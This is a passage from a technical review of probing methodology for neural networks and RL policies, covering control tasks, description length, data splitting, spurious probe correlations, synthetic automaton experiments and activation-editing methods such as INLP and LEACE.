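If a policy has no memory and always takes its most probable action, then in a game without chance the current observation determines everything the agent will do for the rest of the episode. A powerful enough probe could predict those actions from the raw observation by learning to imitate both the policy and the game. It could do the same from any layer that preserves the observation, so even perfect accuracy would not show that the layer holds a plan.

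Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put this limit formally. The mutual information I(T; R) is the average number of bits by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about a label T. Processing cannot add information, so if a network computes R from an input S, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

A policy with memory can hold more than the current observation, but no more than the history that produced the memory.

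The simplest control is to fit the same probe to the raw input. This catches labels that a probe can decode directly from the observation. The Sokoban probes beat this baseline by a wide margin, but it is a weak baseline, because almost any mixing of the input, even by random weights, can make a label easier for a linear probe to decode.

Even an untrained network can mix information from surrounding words, so probing one shows how much of a probe's accuracy doesn't depend on training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, fitted probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, to the language model ELMo. The probe scored 91.3% on ELMo's word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence, and 97.8% on the first layer that takes the sentence into account. When they kept the word vectors but replaced all later weights with random ones,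 it still scored 95.7%. About two thirds of the improvement over the word vectors required no training of the later layers.

The untrained network should process the trained policy's episodes. If it chose its own actions, it would visit different states and produce different labels, so the probe scores for the two networks would not be comparable.

*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) compares two robot policies with the same architecture, training data and optimisation, only one of which also learned to predict the future. The probe predicts the change from the current frame to a future one, so static background doesn't raise its score. Both policies may encode some of this change, because the scene and the robot's own position partly determine what happens next. The relevant measure is therefore the difference in R² between the two policies.

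Even if a probe does clearly better on a trained network than on an untrained one, that does not show that the network learned the information because it was useful. Belinkov describes an experiment in which all of the networks' training examples had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the networks' activations.

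### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The real task was to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever that word appeared, so every "cat" in the data might be labelled an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

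Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For the linear probe on ELMo's first layer, it is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Memorisation could therefore account for much more of its high score on the real task than of the linear probe's. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

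The check remains standard, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it in its original form, but its result can depend on how researchers train the control probe. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) report that a nonlinear probe scored 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones, a selectivity of 33 points. They stopped training on the random tags after as many updates as the real task had taken. Random labels usually take longer to learn, so further training might have reduced the gap.

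A control task is most useful when it reproduces the particular shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied two language models that write out their reasoning. They copied the activations at each point of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied activations. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could predict the outcome fairly well just by detecting position.

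Mehrafarin and Konstas report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average over 25 tasks was 0.836. One control gave each position in the reasoning its own random label, and the probe scored 0.615. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves only each position's success rate. The probe then scored 0.552, so position explains little of the original result.

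Probes on game-playing agents need the same control. If an agent usually explores early in an episode and exploits later, a probe for "exploring" may be detecting how far the episode has progressed.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot help a probe learn random labels. The paper's new type of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. Activations that make individual words easy to identify also make their random tags easy to memorise. A high control score can therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity does not completely separate the two.

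### Counting the effort

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of data. Voita and Titov capture this difference with description length, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations.

In the online method, the sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed. Both sides fit a probe to those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, then refit on everything sent so far. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so labels the probe predicts well need fewer bits.

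Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two possible values, and the first 100 take 1 bit each to encode. If the label is easy to read, a probe fitted to those 100 might encode the next 400 at 0.3 bits each, and the refitted probe might encode the last 500 at 0.2 bits each. The total is 100 + 120 + 100 = 320 bits. If the label is hard to read, the middle block might take 0.9 bits each and the last block still 0.2, for a total of 560 bits. The final probe is equally good in both cases, but it needs more examples when the label is hard to read.

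On ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random tags 515. A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470. On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe sizes. The probe was more accurate on the random tags at eight of those sizes, but the real tags had a shorter description length at all ten.

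### Simple probes or powerful ones?

Hewitt and Liang recommend probes that have little capacity to memorise. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex. A probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (cross-entropy of the probe)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and so gives a tighter bound. On this view, asking whether the activations encode the label or the probe has learned the task is a false choice, because a probe can learn the task only from information in the activations.

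The input still contains at least as much information as the activations. Pimentel and colleagues therefore measure a gain, which is the information in the activations minus the information left after a control function is applied to them. Their control function keeps each word's identity and removes its context. For parts of speech, the language model BERT's activations were more informative than this control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, they were more informative in all the languages analysed, but by at most 12%.

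According to Belinkov, later work found control functions and control tasks almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments. The choice of probe still matters, and for policies it depends on the claim being tested. The strongest probe is best for testing whether a robot's memory retains which cup hides a ball, because the question is whether the information survives. If the question is whether an agent has already chosen its next target, a linear probe is better, because it is less able than a strong probe to work out the choice itself from the positions of everything on the board.

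Running several probes often makes the dispute less important. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used robot policies' activations to predict where objects would be after a sequence of movements. Replacing the linear part of the probe with a nonlinear network raised R² by at most about 0.03. If the nonlinear probe had been much better, the researchers would also have had to fit it to the raw input to see how much it could compute without the policy.

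### Splitting by episode

Suppose an agent plays 100 levels of 50 steps each. It goes for the coin in half of the levels and for the exit in the other half, and every step in a level has the same label, "coin" or "exit". The layer under study has 512 activations, which reflect the layout of the walls but nothing related to the agent's goal.

If the researcher splits the 5,000 steps at random, nearly every level will have steps in both the training and the test set. With more activations than levels, a linear probe can usually fit weights that assign each level its own label. It then labels the test steps almost perfectly because it was trained on the same levels, but it is right only half the time on new ones.

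A control task would expose the mistake, because the probe would do just as well if each level had a random label. Splitting the data by level removes the leak and also shows how little data there is. With 20 test levels, a probe that assigns each level a label at random gets at least 14 right, or 70%, about 6% of the time.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) shows how much the choice of train/test split can change a probe's R². Language models read long sequences generated by processes with hidden states, and linear probes estimated what an ideal observer would believe about those states. These beliefs change slowly, so a random split places test positions between very similar training positions. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² fell only from 0.986 with random positions to 0.976 with held-out sequences. But for one model and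 one slowly changing process, it fell from 0.88 to 0.74, and to 0.64 when the probe was trained on the start of a passage and tested on the rest. The random split also hid a steady decline in R² as a parameter of that process increased.

Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, measured a similar leak in models that predict the flight of a small drone. Replacing a quarter of the training data with excerpts from the test flights lowered the error in predictions one second ahead by 12.1%, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0735 to +0.0011 metres, so the result narrowly missed the criterion Shulman had set in advance. The intervals for half a second and two seconds excluded zero. The size of such a leak is hard to predict, and splitting the data by episode takes little extra work.

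Some studies still split by row. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) does so for a position probe, and states that the result does not measure generalisation to new episodes. Splitting by episode may not be enough either. If an agent plays the same level several times, all those episodes belong on the same side of the split.

### Choosing layers, states and scores

Researchers often fit a probe to every layer and report the best score. Suppose that none of 24 layers encodes the label, and that each probe is scored on 100 test episodes with two equally common labels. Each score then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores were independent, the best would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so their scores are correlated and the upward bias in the best score is smaller, but not zero.

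*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends nested cross-validation, with an inner loop for making choices and an outer loop for scoring them. Both loops have to keep related records together. Mehrafarin and Konstas divide their questions into five folds and choose the probe's penalty strength using only the four folds they are not scoring. They also report all three layers they examined, and their main layer is within 0.003 AUROC of the best. *PRISM* (2026) discloses that it selects the best of 12 training epochs on the same held-out episodes it uses for its reported results. The bias is probably small, because there are 40,000 test excerpts and only 12 epochs to choose from.

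A policy also determines which states appear in the data. If an agent always turns towards a coin as soon as one is near, "near a coin" and "about to turn" coincide in every episode, and a probe trained to detect one will also detect the other. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) collects episodes from both a random and an expert policy, which helps to separate features that coincide under a single policy. However, a random policy may reach states that the trained policy never visits, where the trained policy's activations may be unusual.

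Mehrafarin and Konstas report AUROC instead of accuracy because one label dominates their data, with only 17% of LLaMA's activations leading to a correct answer. But when the examples come from both easy and hard tasks, a probe that predicts whether an agent will fail can get a high AUROC by recognising the hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore also calculates AUROC within each task, where recognising the task doesn't help.

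### Surface differences between data sets

Examples with different labels can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the network. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a language model saw certain texts in training. These probes learn to separate activations for texts that were probably in the training data from activations for texts that were not. Braun first fitted a classifier to surface features of the texts, such as length, punctuation and character sequences, which do not depend on the model's computation.

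On WikiMIA, a widely used test set, this classifier reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. The two groups of texts come from different periods and so differ in topic and vocabulary, which means a probe that separates them may not have detected any memory of training. On texts from the Pile, a large collection that its creators had divided into training and validation sets, the classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which is about chance, so a probe that separated those sets would be much better evidence of such memory.

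Three distances predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse reaches the cheese, so a probe on the maze network's activations should have to beat that accuracy, not just the majority baseline.

But subtracting the surface score can produce false positives if the surface baseline is weak, so the researcher has to make that baseline as strong as possible. In Braun's simulations with no real effect, increasing the number of surface features from 96 to 1,200 lowered the baseline's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.57, because the larger classifier was harder to fit. The activations then appeared to add information, and the rate of false detections rose from 3% to 99%.

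Braun also compared each result with those from shuffled labels, refitting the probe after every shuffle. On a model deliberately trained on a random part of a test set, one of four comparisons seemed significant (p = 0.0075). After Braun allowed for uncertainty in the baseline, p rose to 0.0745.

### What activations add to a forecast

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested whether access to an agent's internal computation improves forecasts of its behaviour. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, then trained networks to predict each agent's next five actions, counting a forecast as correct only if all five were right. The baseline predictor received the current board and action, and the other predictors received the agent's inner state as well.

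MuZero searches through future moves with a learned model of the game, and the inner state used for it was the line of play that its search had visited most. Adding this raised accuracy from 40% to 87%, which is unsurprising because the added input is a list of intended moves. The activations brought a moderate gain for the DRC, the type of agent whose memory holds the plans described earlier, and for IMPALA, a simpler agent without planning. In their slides, Chung and colleagues call the gain for IMPALA minimal.

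The gains of the DRC and IMPALA have two possible explanations. The activations may contain plans, or they may describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The second is more likely for IMPALA, because this version had no memory and always took its most probable action. The board therefore already determined its next five moves, and the activations could only make those moves easier to predict. The DRC has a memory, and later experiments that edited this memory support the first explanation.

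The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The activations of the DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because the colour had no effect on reward and the agents ignored it. Simulating either agent in an accurate learned model of the game worked better than reading any agent's inner state. When the model was inaccurate, action predictions from explicit plans generally degraded less than those from simulation.

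All these predictors were deep networks, so the results show what activations add when the predictor is powerful. *Chameleon* (2026) uses linear probes and tests them only at moments when the current observation is not enough to determine the answer. In one task, a robot watches a shell game and must later choose among three cups that look the same. A probe is tested on the robot's current visual input and on its memory, using episodes that were not in the probe's training data. If it can identify the right cup only from the memory, the policy has retained something that the camera no longer shows. The shell game has only 30 test cases, and guessing gets 10 right on average with a standard deviation of 2.6, so only a large difference would be convincing.

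### When a probe fails

A failed linear probe shows only that this type of probe could not read the label from this layer with this much data. Early studies often went further and took low accuracy to mean that the network does not represent the property. In Chung and colleagues' experiment, adding IMPALA's earlier layers slightly improved the forecasts about the blue square, perhaps because those layers still encoded its position.

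Mehrafarin and Konstas found a clearer case. On a task about judging causes, their probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. When they used the same activations to calculate a separate direction for each question, and turned the model's activations towards it, accuracy rose from 56% to 86%. Successful and unsuccessful activations may differ along a different direction for each question, which a single linear boundary would miss. Calculating these directions required knowing the correct answers, so the higher accuracy is not a fair measure of the model's ability, but it shows that the probe missed something.

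A negative result is more informative if researchers show that their method would have found an effect. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* includes a positive control, a feature that encodes the outcome, alongside random noise and shuffled labels. If the probe fails on the positive control, the procedure is faulty. Braun planted effects of known size in simulated activations and found that the method detected a difference of one to two accuracy points about 80% of the time. A negative result is then evidence against larger effects, to the extent that the simulated activations resemble those of the real network.

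A probe's failure is most informative when a powerful probe can read a label from the observation but not from a layer that all later processing must pass through. If the probe had enough training data, the network has probably discarded the information by that layer, so later layers cannot use it.

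## Experiments in which the true state of the task is known

For most policies, nobody knows what information the network contains, so nobody can check whether a probe's score reflects it accurately. Some researchers have therefore built tasks with known answers, so they can test a probe on a network that certainly encodes the information or on one that does not.

### An automaton the agent cannot see

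Allchin built such a task from finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. In the parity automaton the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is "even" or "odd", depending on how many 1s have appeared so far.

The agent sees every symbol but never the state. At each step it has a 0.5 chance of choosing the symbol, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent receives a reward only at the end, which is 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state ("even" for parity) and 0 otherwise. The symbols determine the state exactly, so the agent only has to compute it and remember it.

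Since the automaton is known, so is the best achievable return. Let V(q, r) be the probability of success under the best possible play from state q with r steps left, c the chance that the agent controls a step, and δ(q, a) the state that follows q after symbol a. Then

V(q, 0) = 1 if q is accepting, otherwise 0

V(q, r) = c · (highest V(δ(q, a), r − 1) over a) + (1 − c) · (average V(δ(q, a), r − 1) over a)

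In a parity episode of two symbols, with one step left, one symbol leads to "even" and the other to "odd", whatever the current state, so V is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for both states. With two steps left, both possible next states are worth 0.75, so V is again 0.75, as it is for longer episodes. Only the last symbol matters, and an agent that controls it and knows the parity can make the count even. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 of the best return, and an agent that has lost track of the parity can do no better.

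Allchin reports reward as a share of this best return, next to the accuracy of a linear probe for the true state. As a third measurement, which serves as a ceiling, Allchin trains the same type of network to predict the state from labels. A GRU, a small recurrent network, reached 100% accuracy this way, even in episodes four times as long as those it had trained on. So if a GRU trained by reward alone does not encode the state, the architecture is not the reason. A plain transformer scored only 54% on parity in long episodes, so a failed probe on a transformer would have been much harder to interpret.

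### Stronger training, better knowledge of the state

Allchin first compared two training algorithms. A2C is REINFORCE with an estimate of the expected return subtracted from the actual one. PPO makes several updates from each batch of episodes but limits how far they can move the policy. Each algorithm either credited every step with the full final reward or discounted it for earlier steps. The second task, mod_3, reads the symbols as a binary number and accepts multiples of 3. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the majority baseline, and all figures are averages over five training runs:

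| Training | Parity reward | Parity probe gap | mod_3 reward | mod_3 probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Random play | 0.67 | | 0.48 | |

Before running PPO, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations for A2C's failure, a weak algorithm or the way credit reaches each step, and what result would favour each. The results in the table favour a weak algorithm, because changing the algorithm affects the parity probe's results much more than changing the credit scheme does. On mod_3 the credit scheme matters too, though in opposite directions for the two algorithms. Several of the intervals are wide (±0.12 for both discounted mod_3 gaps).

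The gap of 0.34 on mod_3 is nearly as large as the 0.36 reached by an agent trained with an additional loss for predicting the true state. A successful agent probably spends more of its time in a few states, which raises the majority baseline and reduces the largest possible gap.

With five times as much training, A2C reached a reward of 0.95 and a gap of 0.34 on mod_3, so its earlier failure there was due to too little training. The extra training changed nothing on parity.

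### Encoded, or encoded and badly used?

Allchin distinguishes two failures. In a perception gap, the trained policy does not encode the state, although the network could. In a planning gap, a probe can read the state, but the policy still earns little reward. On a task that accepts sequences ending in 1000, the probe gap was 0.62 and the reward was 0.41. On a 20-state automaton for checking EAN barcodes, the probe gap was 0.03 and the reward was 0.18. Measuring reward alone could not have distinguished these failures. Across the nine tasks where reward fell at least 0.25 short of the best, probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

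A planning gap does not show whether the policy uses the state at all, so Allchin applied the editing test described at the start to a similar task, which accepts sequences ending in 101. Across five training runs, 4% to 47% of edits along the probe's direction changed the agent's preferred action in the way the rules imply, compared with 4% to 7% of edits along random directions. The probe's direction did better than random directions in three runs but not in the other two. The label "encoded but poorly acted on" therefore covers both policies that seem to ignore the decoded state and policies that respond to it but still choose badly.

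The edits worked better in seven policies trained with the additional loss for predicting the state. In those policies, 32% to 68% of the edits succeeded, compared with 0% to 21% for random directions. This is good evidence that those policies use the state, but the additional loss explicitly trained them to encode it. The agents also have only one goal in each task, so these edits don't test whether encoded information determines which goal an agent pursues.

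### A warning before training

Parity is hard to learn because no symbol sends two different states to the same one. The symbol 0 leaves the state unchanged and 1 swaps the two states. Automata with this property are called permutation automata. Earlier symbols always continue to affect the state, so the agent has to keep a running count. An automaton whose state is the last symbol also has two states, but each new symbol erases the effect of everything before it.

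To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five GRU agents on each with PPO. An automaton failed the state probe if average recovery was below 0.5. It counted as solved if it passed the probe and reward was at least 0.85.

| Automata | Failed the state probe | State decodable, low reward | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation | 86 | 8 | 9 |
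| 50 others | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The failure rates of 83% and 40% do not depend much on the choice of probe. A nonlinear probe confirmed 103 of the 106 failures. Moving the cut-off anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 kept the rate for permutation automata between 75% and 87%.

A second predictor, control leverage, measures how much of the advantage of full control an agent can get with partial control. Combined with the permutation property, it ranked all 15 of the original, hand-picked tasks correctly. It predicted poorly on the new automata, where 30 of the 38 permutation automata that it marked as easy failed the probe.

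Allchin also selected the sample so that permutation automata would be common. Permutation automata with low leverage make up only about 1% of random automata suitable for the test. Since 40% of the others also fail, the others would probably account for most failures in an unselected sample. The property is therefore a useful warning of failure, but its absence is only weak evidence that an automaton will not fail.

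In the same results, the state was decodable in 26 of the 28 automata with a reward of 0.85 or more, so high reward without a decodable state is possible but rare here. Of the 106 automata that failed the probe, 104 also had a reward below 0.85. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts and Bolland, 2022) reports a compatible pattern in agents that have to infer a hidden state from incomplete observations. Agents whose memory carried more information about the probable state earned higher returns, and information about irrelevant variables declined during training.

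### Why parity is hard to learn from reward

Suppose the agent chooses a symbol early in a parity episode and the environment later draws one at random. That single draw makes "even" and "odd" equally likely, so unless the agent reacts to it, the final reward is unrelated to the early choice. Allchin proves a bound on the resulting learning signal for policies that do not yet react to later symbols. It shrinks with the number of later steps s in proportion to

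(c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ

where σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For parity σ is 0, so with c = 0.5 and ten later steps the factor is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. An agent that has learned to react to later symbols escapes the bound, so this explains why learning is slow to start without proving that it must fail.

Results from a modified task support the idea that the reward signal is the bottleneck. On mod_5, which accepts multiples of 5, agents averaged a reward of 0.50 and a probe gap of 0.14 when an additional channel showed them only noise. When the channel revealed the state on 10% of steps, the averages rose to 0.90 and 0.38. Adding a loss for predicting the channel raised them further, to 0.93 and 0.47.

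### A good score for a concept that is absent

The supervised ceiling protects against blaming the network's architecture for something the network never learned. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) deliberately produced the opposite error, finding information that is not there.

Kumar and colleagues generated sentences with and without number words, and made some of them longer with filler. They trained a network to detect number words using only sentences with the same length label, so length could not help it. Then they fitted a probe for length to the network's representation. When length and number words were unrelated in the probe's data, the probe scored about 50%, which is chance. As they raised the share of sentences in which the two labels agreed, the score rose too, although length was still absent from the representation.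 They found the same effect with real sentence pairs, using a network trained to detect contradictions and a probe for the presence of words such as "never".

Suppose a policy's activations encode whether an enemy is near but nothing about the coin. If "enemy near" and "coin near" agree in 80% of levels, and each is true half the time, a probe for "coin near" can use the enemy information instead and score 80%, a recovery of 0.6. It will score about the same on held-out levels from the same source. A control task with random labels will not reveal the problem, because randomising the labels also removes the correlation. Scoring the two kinds of level separately will reveal it, because the probe is right in every level where the labels agree and wrong in all the others.

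Kumar and colleagues turn this comparison into a spuriousness score. They divide the probe's accuracy on examples that break the correlation by the accuracy of a clean probe on the same examples. The clean probe is fitted to data without the correlation. The score is the absolute difference between this ratio and 1. The coin probe has 0% accuracy on those levels, so it scores 1, while a probe as accurate as the clean one scores 0.

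### Why a probe uses a feature it does not need

One might hope that a probe would ignore the correlated feature if the concept itself were encoded perfectly. Kumar and colleagues prove that it often will not. Consider four examples with two features, where the sign of the first always gives the right label:

| Label | Concept feature z₁ | Other feature z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1 |
| No | −1 | −1 |
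| Yes | 3 | −1 |
| No | −3 | 1 |

A clean probe uses z₁ alone, so its boundary is the line z₁ = 0, and the nearest examples are 1 unit away. A mixed probe uses z₁ + z₂, which is 2 or −2 for every example. Dividing 2 by the length of the probe's weight vector, √2, gives each example's distance from the boundary, 1.41 units. Both probes classify every example correctly, but the mixed one has the larger margin, so a method that maximises the margin produces the mixed probe. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution on separable data if it is trained for long enough.

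The difference appears on new data. If z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −1, the correct label is "yes", but the mixed probe outputs "no" because z₁ + z₂ = −0.5.

The theorem requires only that the other feature separate the labels among the examples nearest to the clean boundary. In the table, the sign of z₂ matches the label in just two of the four examples, so it is uncorrelated with the label overall, and checking for a correlation would have given no warning.

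An agent's own behaviour can create such correlations, and it probably did in Allchin's experiments. When the networks processed random play instead of the agents' own episodes, ten automata that had passed the state probe failed it, and recovery on mod_5 fell from 0.48 to 0.26.

### What later work has answered

One remedy is to fit probes for the concept and the correlated feature together. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) require the two weight vectors to be perpendicular. In the example above, the second probe needs z₂, which leaves z₁ for the first. They developed the method for concept erasure, and it separated the concept from the correlated feature better than earlier methods on image and text benchmarks. It needs labels for the correlated feature, so it cannot help with a feature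 nobody has thought of. It also works best if the network encodes the two in perpendicular directions.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how common the problem is in an ordinary image classifier, ResNet50. For each of 148 kinds of object, they fitted a probe and collected images that it wrongly flagged as containing the object. They then trained a second probe to tell these false alarms from other images without the object. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second probe detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard probe. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions.

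This shows convincingly that accuracy is a poor guide to what a probe has learned, but it does not show that most of the standard probe's accuracy is spurious. The second probe's training images were selected using the first, so the two would resemble each other somewhat anyway. And if the first probe did detect horses, its false positives might be cows, which share many features with horses. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking whether a probe responds to the part of the image that contains the object. They found that this alignment was better when probes used the same weights at every position, as the Sokoban probes do.

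### From small automata to large policies

Allchin repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 language models, and some measurements became harder to interpret. On mod_7 with eight symbols, a probe on the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.87 before any reinforcement learning, where chance is about 0.14. A high score after training would therefore not show that the model had learned the state from reward, so the untrained model is a better baseline than chance.

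Reward and probe score did not closely track each other during training. In one run, reward fell from 0.96 to 0.86 over 15 updates, while the probe score fell from 1.00 to 0.46. In another, reward collapsed to 0.06, below random play, while the probe score was still 0.78. No run combined high reward with a probe score at chance.

The ceiling also became much less useful. When Allchin fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters to predict the state directly, recovery on the mod_3, mod_5 and mod_7 counters was 0.48 to 0.62 with eight symbols and 0.13 to 0.25 with 24. More fine-tuning might have raised these figures, so they are lower bounds on what the models could encode. A failed probe on long sequences is therefore harder to interpret than it is for a GRU.

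Larger models show a related problem. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on directions for Manhattan taxi journeys. A linear probe identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained model. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same onward directions, but the models' predictions met this condition in only 5% to 50% of cases.

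Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the models' moves with random legal turns. The share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 8% for a model trained on shortest routes, but did not change for a model trained on random walks. The models' probe scores, 0.91 and 0.99 respectively, did not predict such a large difference.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) looked for a link between the moves of chess models with 86 million parameters and the board decoded from them by a linear probe. The study used an opponent that chose legal moves to make the decoded board as wrong as possible. If the models relied on that board, this should have provoked illegal moves. In all 12 models trained on random games, this opponent provoked fewer illegal moves than one that moved at random. When the models trained on 10 million such games did make an illegal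 move against it, the move was also illegal on the decoded board in at least 85% of cases.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of their models. That is reasonable for the board they decoded, but they read it from the last layer, where little computation remains. Earlier layers may already have used the same information to choose the move. They also found that the change in activations that would improve the move is almost perpendicular to the change that would improve the decoded board. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are also almost perpendicular.

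The toy results carry over to large policies to different degrees. The two-feature argument is about the geometry of linear probes, so it applies to a network of any size. The 83% failure rate comes from one algorithm, one small network and a selected set of automata. The warning about permutation automata may seldom matter in ordinary work. Allchin extracted automata from seven logs of real processes, including loan applications and hospital billing, and none was a permutation automaton.

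Researchers can't list every state or compute the best possible return for a household robot or a coding agent, so they can't make the full set of measurements. They could still plant a known variable in a realistic task, such as a counter that determines which of two tools will work, and vary it independently of everything else. They would then know the true value of that variable and could check their probes against it, on the same network whose other contents they want to read.

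## Changing activations to test whether the policy uses what a probe finds

A policy may not use a planted variable even if a probe can decode it perfectly. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene, and they can change the network's activations in several ways.

### Four kinds of edit

In this table, h is the vector of activations at one layer, v is any direction, and d is a direction of length 1:

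| Edit | New activations | Source of the new value |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction | h + αv | The researcher chooses the strength α |
| Setting an activation | h, with one entry replaced by c | The researcher chooses c |
| Swapping | h + d · (d·(hₛ − h)) | hₛ comes from another run |
| Erasing | h, with the variation that reveals a concept removed | A formula fitted to labelled data |

Researchers usually pair a probe with an edit that adds a direction to the activations, and the Sokoban studies used this edit to steer plans. Its weakness is that researchers can choose any α, and adding almost any direction with a large enough α will change the policy's behavior.

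Swapping avoids that choice. If h is (1, 4), hₛ is (5, 2) and d is (1, 0), the swap gives (5, 4), and the 5 is a value the network itself produced. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also trains d so that the swap produces the output the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

An edit that steers the agent shows that information at this layer can control the action. Erasing the information tests whether the policy normally depends on it. A policy with two copies of the information might respond to the edit but not to the erasure.

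### Erasing information with a projection

Suppose a layer has two activations, and a researcher records them in four mazes where the cheese is near or far:

| Cheese | Activations | Second number removed | Difference of means removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Near | (−1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, 0.5) |
| Far | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) | (−1.5, 0.5) |
| Far | (1, −2) | (1, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) |

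A probe that reads only the second number classifies all four mazes correctly. Setting that number to zero makes this probe useless, but a new probe can still classify three of the four correctly by answering "near" when the first number is above 1.5. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which fits a probe, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until new probes fail. In this example, a second round would remove the first number too, leaving both at zero.

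The last column needs only one projection. The near mazes have a mean of (0.5, 1.5) and the far mazes (−0.5, −1.5), so the difference is (1, 3). For the first maze, the projection subtracts

(2×1 + 1×3) / (1² + 3²) = 0.5

copies of (1, 3), which gives (1.5, −0.5). Each near maze now has the same activations as one of the far mazes, so no probe can tell the two groups apart, and the layer still has one dimension of variation left.

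The single projection also works better on real data. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), removing the difference of means hid gender in word vectors from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that every round of INLP also shortens the vectors, so enough rounds would reduce them to zero.

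When activations are correlated or have different variances, the projection needs a correction, which *LEACE* (2023) supplies. For a concept with two values, its formula comes to

x′ = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

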